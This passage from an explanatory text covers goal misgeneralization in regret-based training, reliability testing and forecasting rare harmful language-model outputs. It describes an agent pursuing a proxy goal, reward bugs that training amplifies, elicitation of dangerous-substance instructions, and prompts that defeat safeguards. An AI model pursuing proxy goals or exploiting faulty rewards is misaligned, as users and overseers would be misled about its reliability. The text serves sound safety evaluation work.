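The first assumption is that training can include distinguishing levels. When α was 0, the standard methods failed, because prioritised level replay had no distinguishing levels to store and ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese. When the researchers let the edits place the cheese anywhere, ACCEL learned the true goal even with α at 0. The designer does not need to know the proxy goal, but the generator or the edits must be able to change whatever distinguishes the proxy goal from the true one. If nothing available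 before deployment can do that, choosing levels by regret cannot help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other methods for that case, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

The second assumption is that the reward is correct in the rare levels. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese in one of every 10,000 mazes. Under domain randomisation, a mouse that always goes to the cheese loses almost no reward. But its regret in the faulty mazes is 1, so a regret-based method would select them and train the mouse to do what the bug rewards. Programming tests with wrong expected outputs have the same effect. A program that copies the mistake can pass them, so a correct program has positive regret.

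Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future methods treat the reward in rare levels as uncertain. Rewards are often least reliable in those levels, as with the robot whose designer never thought about lava, so a reliable reward may be the harder assumption to satisfy outside a maze.

The proof of the second theorem also relied on the mouse seeing the whole maze. Suppose some levels have a prize behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can open only one. Whatever it does, its regret is at least 0.5 for one of the two prize positions. The lowest maximum regret any agent can achieve is therefore 0.5, so an agent can have a regret of 0.5 in every ordinary maze and still satisfy the objective.

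Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that choosing levels by regret can stop learning early. Once the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible, the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall, although the agent could still improve on others. The paper also proposes a stricter objective, which only some minimax regret policies satisfy, and an algorithm called ReMiDi. In the experiments, agents trained with ReMiDi kept learning after ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

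### Selecting levels by learnability

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue that current estimates of regret are too poor to select levels by, and propose using learnability instead. If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and is 0 for levels that it always or never solves. Calculating learnability requires only repeated attempts at the level, not an estimate of the best attainable score.

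They tested this in JaxNav, a simulated robot navigation task. All the methods had similar average success rates, but agents trained by learnability did better on the levels they found hardest. The only other method that did as well was a version of regret selection that used true failure rates and excluded unsolvable levels. When the researchers let that version draw from all levels, it did badly because it favoured unsolvable ones. Their results suggest that the problem is with the estimates of regret rather than with regret itself.

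Learnability may be less suitable for correcting a wrong goal. A maze where the mouse always goes to the corner and never finds the cheese has a learnability of 0, the same as an impossible maze. If the mouse finds the cheese by accident once in 100 attempts, learnability rises only to about 0.01, far below that of a maze it solves half the time. The regret estimate based on actual scores jumps from 0 to 0.99 after that one success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, so this disadvantage is still a prediction.

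### More capable agents and language models

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing rare levels that expose a wrong goal. Their experiments give this some support, because the more flexible method did best when its estimates were exact. But a more capable adversary would also be better at finding errors in the reward, and ACCEL's result in Keys and Chests shows that a flexible search can amplify a bad estimate.

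These experiments used small networks in mazes and games. The same calculation is possible for a language model, with a prompt in place of a level. If a model attempts a programming task eight times and passes the tests once, its best score minus its average is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, so the task would have a high priority. That priority is reasonable if the tests are correct. But if a learned reward model scores the outputs, the highest-scoring of eight essays may be the one it overrates most. This error would raise the estimated regret, and training would concentrate on the prompts where the reward model is least reliable.

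## What a good test score says about use in the world

Coevolution and regret-based training search for inputs on which candidates fail. This helps improve a candidate, but its failure rate on those inputs is not its failure rate in use, because the search favors inputs that cause failures. Testing on inputs sampled as they arise in use does estimate that rate. But when failures are rare, candidates pass nearly every such test, so the results do little to distinguish them.

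### Finding faults or measuring reliability

In software engineering, an operational profile describes how a program is used. Musa (1999) defines it as the complete set of the program's functions with their probabilities of occurrence. In his example of a telephone service, fax calls make up 15% of operations. An operational profile is a coarse description of the deployment distribution Q.

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compared testing on inputs drawn from the operational profile with testing on inputs chosen to expose faults. They assumed that programmers perfectly fix every failure they see, and asked how often the program would still fail in use.

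They divide a program's failing inputs into regions, each of which a single fix removes. Suppose region i causes a failure in a share q_i of uses, and testers run T_i tests that each have a probability d_i of hitting it. The expected failure rate after the fixes is

the sum over i of q_i · (1 − d_i)^(T_i)

When tests are representative, d_i equals q_i and every test counts towards every region, so the regions that cause the most failures in use tend to disappear first. Fault-finding tests can do better if the testers guess correctly where the program is weak.

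In one example, a program has 20 failure regions. One causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and the other 19 each cause a failure in 1 of every 10,000. Fault-finding testers divide the inputs into 20 groups, with one region in each, and test the groups equally. They are good at exposing the first region, because each test in its group has a 5% chance of triggering the failure, but bad at exposing the other 19, where the chance per test is 1 in 100,000.

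| Tests run | Failures per 10,000 uses after fault-finding tests | Failures per 10,000 uses after representative tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 400 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| 1,318 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 7 |

The fault-finding tests soon remove the large region and then achieve almost nothing. After 400 tests, they have still produced a more reliable program than the representative tests, although the representative tests were slightly more likely to have exposed at least one failure (69% against 64%). A high count of faults found can also mislead, because fixing 100 faults that each affect one use in 10 million prevents only one failure per 100,000 uses.

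Neither kind of testing is always better for improving a program. When the goal is to measure a program, Frankl and colleagues point out that the results of fault-finding tests don't necessarily reflect how often it fails in use. Even if such tests led programmers to remove every fault, the results could not show that none remained.

### What a clean test record rules out

Representative tests give a simple bound when a candidate passes all of them. As in the first section, a candidate with a true failure rate of θ passes n independent tests with probability (1 − θ)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for θ gives

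θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability.

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests do not rule out a rate that would cause 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes 3 million tests with no failures.

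*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) describes a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without such an accident to be confident that the car was worth deploying.

The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests, and only if the tests are independent. Related tests, such as benchmark questions that share a weakness, provide less evidence. For example, 300 questions in ten wordings each make 3,000 tests, but they may support only the bound for 300 tests, which is 1 in 100. Tests that programmers have used to fix the program do not count toward the bound, because the program was changed to pass them.

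### Importance sampling

Testers can draw inputs from a distribution with many failures and still estimate the failure rate in use, if they know how much more common each input is in the test. Let c(x) be 1 if the candidate fails on input x and 0 if it passes. Its failure rate in use is

the sum over x of Q(x) · c(x) = the sum over x of D(x) · [Q(x)/D(x)] · c(x)

The right side is an average over the test distribution D, with each failure weighted by Q(x)/D(x). So testers draw n inputs from D, add up the weights of the ones the candidate fails, and divide by n. This method is called importance sampling.

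For example, suppose 0.1% of real inputs are unusual, and a candidate fails on 20% of those and never on the rest. Its failure rate in use is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. A test of 1,000 representative inputs has an 82% chance of finding no failures.

If half the test inputs are odd instead, 1,000 tests produce about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02%, which is correct. Its standard error is about 9.5% of the rate. Representative testing would need about 555,000 tests for the same precision.

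The estimate is right on average only if D can produce every input from use on which the candidate can fail. Suppose a third kind of input makes up 0.5% of use, the candidate fails on half of it, and the testers left it out. The true failure rate is now 0.27%, but the estimate is still 0.02%, with the same small standard error. The testers could check whether the weights average 1 over all the tests, as they should. Leaving out the third kind lowers the expected average to 0.995, but with 1,000 tests, chance alone moves the average by about 0.03, so the testers wouldn't notice the difference.

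A test that includes the third kind only very rarely is not much better. If the third kind makes up 1 in 10,000 test inputs, each failure on it has a weight of 50. About 95% of test runs contain no such failure and give an estimate near 0.02%. In most of the others, a single failure raises the estimate to about 5%, almost 19 times the true rate. The average over many runs is correct, but a tester usually has only one run.

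### Rare failures of simulated robots and cars

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling on two simulated agents. One had to keep a humanoid body standing, and the other drove a car around randomly generated tracks. A fall or a collision with a wall counted as a failure.

The best test distribution is proportional to Q(x)·√f(x), where f(x) is the probability that the agent fails from starting situation x. Nobody knows f in advance, and the final agents failed too rarely to provide enough data to estimate it. So the researchers trained a network to predict failures from data on earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often. To choose a test, they drew a situation from Q and kept it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted failure rate.

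The median humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 random episodes. Training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes, so testers who ran that many random episodes could still have missed every failure. The researchers also used the network in a simpler way, sampling many situations and running the agent on those the network rated riskiest. With this method, they needed about 33 episodes to find a failure.

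Estimating the failure rate takes more tests than finding one failure, because the sample has to cover every way of failing. The new method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For the car, the new method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

The researchers could check these estimates because simulation let them run up to 20 million ordinary episodes to measure the true rates, and they knew Q exactly because they had written the program that generated the situations. A company that tests cars on real roads has neither advantage. The method also assumes that the final agent fails in situations like those where earlier agents failed. A new kind of failure that appeared late in training could receive too little testing, as in the example with the third kind of input.

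### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small representative sample instead of searching for failures. A language model gives varying answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that has produced only harmless answers still has some probability of producing a harmful one. The paper calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. It measures how close the model is to failing, even when tests have found no failures.

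They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to rarer prompts.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Three more tenfold increases bring it to 2.9, so the riskiest of a million prompts is forecast to produce a harmful answer about 5% of the time.

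Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models, using prompts that another model had written to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low in 72%.

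Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

A deployment can also be risky when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from samples of 1,000, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

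The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the sample, and the sample and the deployment always came from the same distribution. A real deployment can involve billions of prompts, so a forecast for it would have to extrapolate much further than the experiments did.

### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts from the WildChat collection that were marked as toxic. The risk was that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

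They identify two reasons a forecast may be too low. The highest scores may rise faster than a straight line predicts, or the deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks. If 0.32% of prompts are of this kind, a sample of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Fitting the line differently cannot correct for prompts missing from the sample.

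The original results may have been better because Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance from a single instruction, which probably made those prompts much more alike than real conversations are.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) had a more favourable result. It used a sample of 30% of its queries to reliably predict the risk of the other 70%. But the 7,725 queries were 309 questions in 25 wordings each. If the split was random, almost every question appeared on both sides, so the sample was unlikely to lack a whole kind of query. The set it predicted was also only 2.3 times as large as the sample.

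Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line used in the forecast, which reduces the forecast error. They include a safeguard against making the model riskier. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this fine-tuning cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer.

In one version without the safeguard, the model became easier to forecast, with the squared error falling from 2.9 to 0.33, but its highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

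### When the deployment distribution is unknown or changes

Frankl and colleagues note that a detailed operational profile is often impossible to obtain, and that even a crude one takes considerable effort. Testers who don't know the profile can still work out how wrong their assumption about it would have to be to matter. The coverage bound for learned rewards applies here too. If no input is more than C times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most C times the failure rate in the tests.

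For example, suppose 150 of the 3,000 clean tests were legal questions, and after release the share of legal questions rises from 5% to 50%. C is then 10, so the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If some inputs never appeared in the tests, C has no limit and the clean tests give no bound.

Another option is to measure failure rates under an artificial distribution that anyone can reproduce. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts, then estimate how often the model being tested responds with extremely long or repetitive text. Their method keeps the prompts with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If two rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 30% of the responses in the final group count as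 extreme, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

These estimates can take as few as 200 tests to produce, and they let developers compare models under the same conditions. But they varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

Developers with access to real conversations can build evaluations from production traffic, but that traffic changes too. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than they did when a new model replaced it. Updates to the models' instructions may account for some of this variation. The team had drawn conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that using the most recent ones might have been better.

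The hardest case is when the distribution of inputs changes in response to the candidate. If one user finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards and posts it online, a one-in-a-billion input can become common within a day. The failure rate measured before release is then almost irrelevant, and whether anyone can find such a prompt matters more. Fault-finding tests address that question imperfectly. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking at the wrong kind of input. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment, which would give some warning as use changes.

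### Choosing between candidates that have never failed

If two candidates both pass 3,000 tests, the rule of three gives the same upper bound on their failure rates, even if one is much safer. If one fails in 1 of 10,000 uses and the other in 1 of 100,000, there is a 72% chance that both pass every test.

Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid agent. With random testing, 36 had still not failed by the end of the evaluation, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those. Importance sampling soon revealed the weaker versions, and the agent they selected with it was more than three times as reliable as the one they selected with random testing. For language models, elicitation probabilities could serve the same purpose, because two models that have never produced a harmful answer can differ in how likely they were to produce one.

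Without such measurements, the comparison depends on what testers believed beforehand. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini observe that people often form such beliefs arbitrarily. Suppose two programs each have an even chance of containing a fault. A fault would make the first fail in 1 of 1,000 tests and the second in 1 of 10,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the first has a 5% chance of being faulty and the second 43%. Yet their expected failure rates are nearly equal, at 4.7 and 4.3 per 100,000 uses, because a fault in the second program would cause fewer failures. All four figures depend on the initial guess of even odds.

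Picking a winner from many candidates also makes the rule of three less reliable. If 50 candidates each fail in 1 of 700 uses, and each is run on its own 3,000 tests, the chance that at least one passes every test is about even. Anyone who selected that candidate and applied the rule would wrongly conclude that it fails in fewer than 1 of 1,000 uses. The bound is valid if the selected candidate then passes 3,000 new tests that weren't used to choose it.
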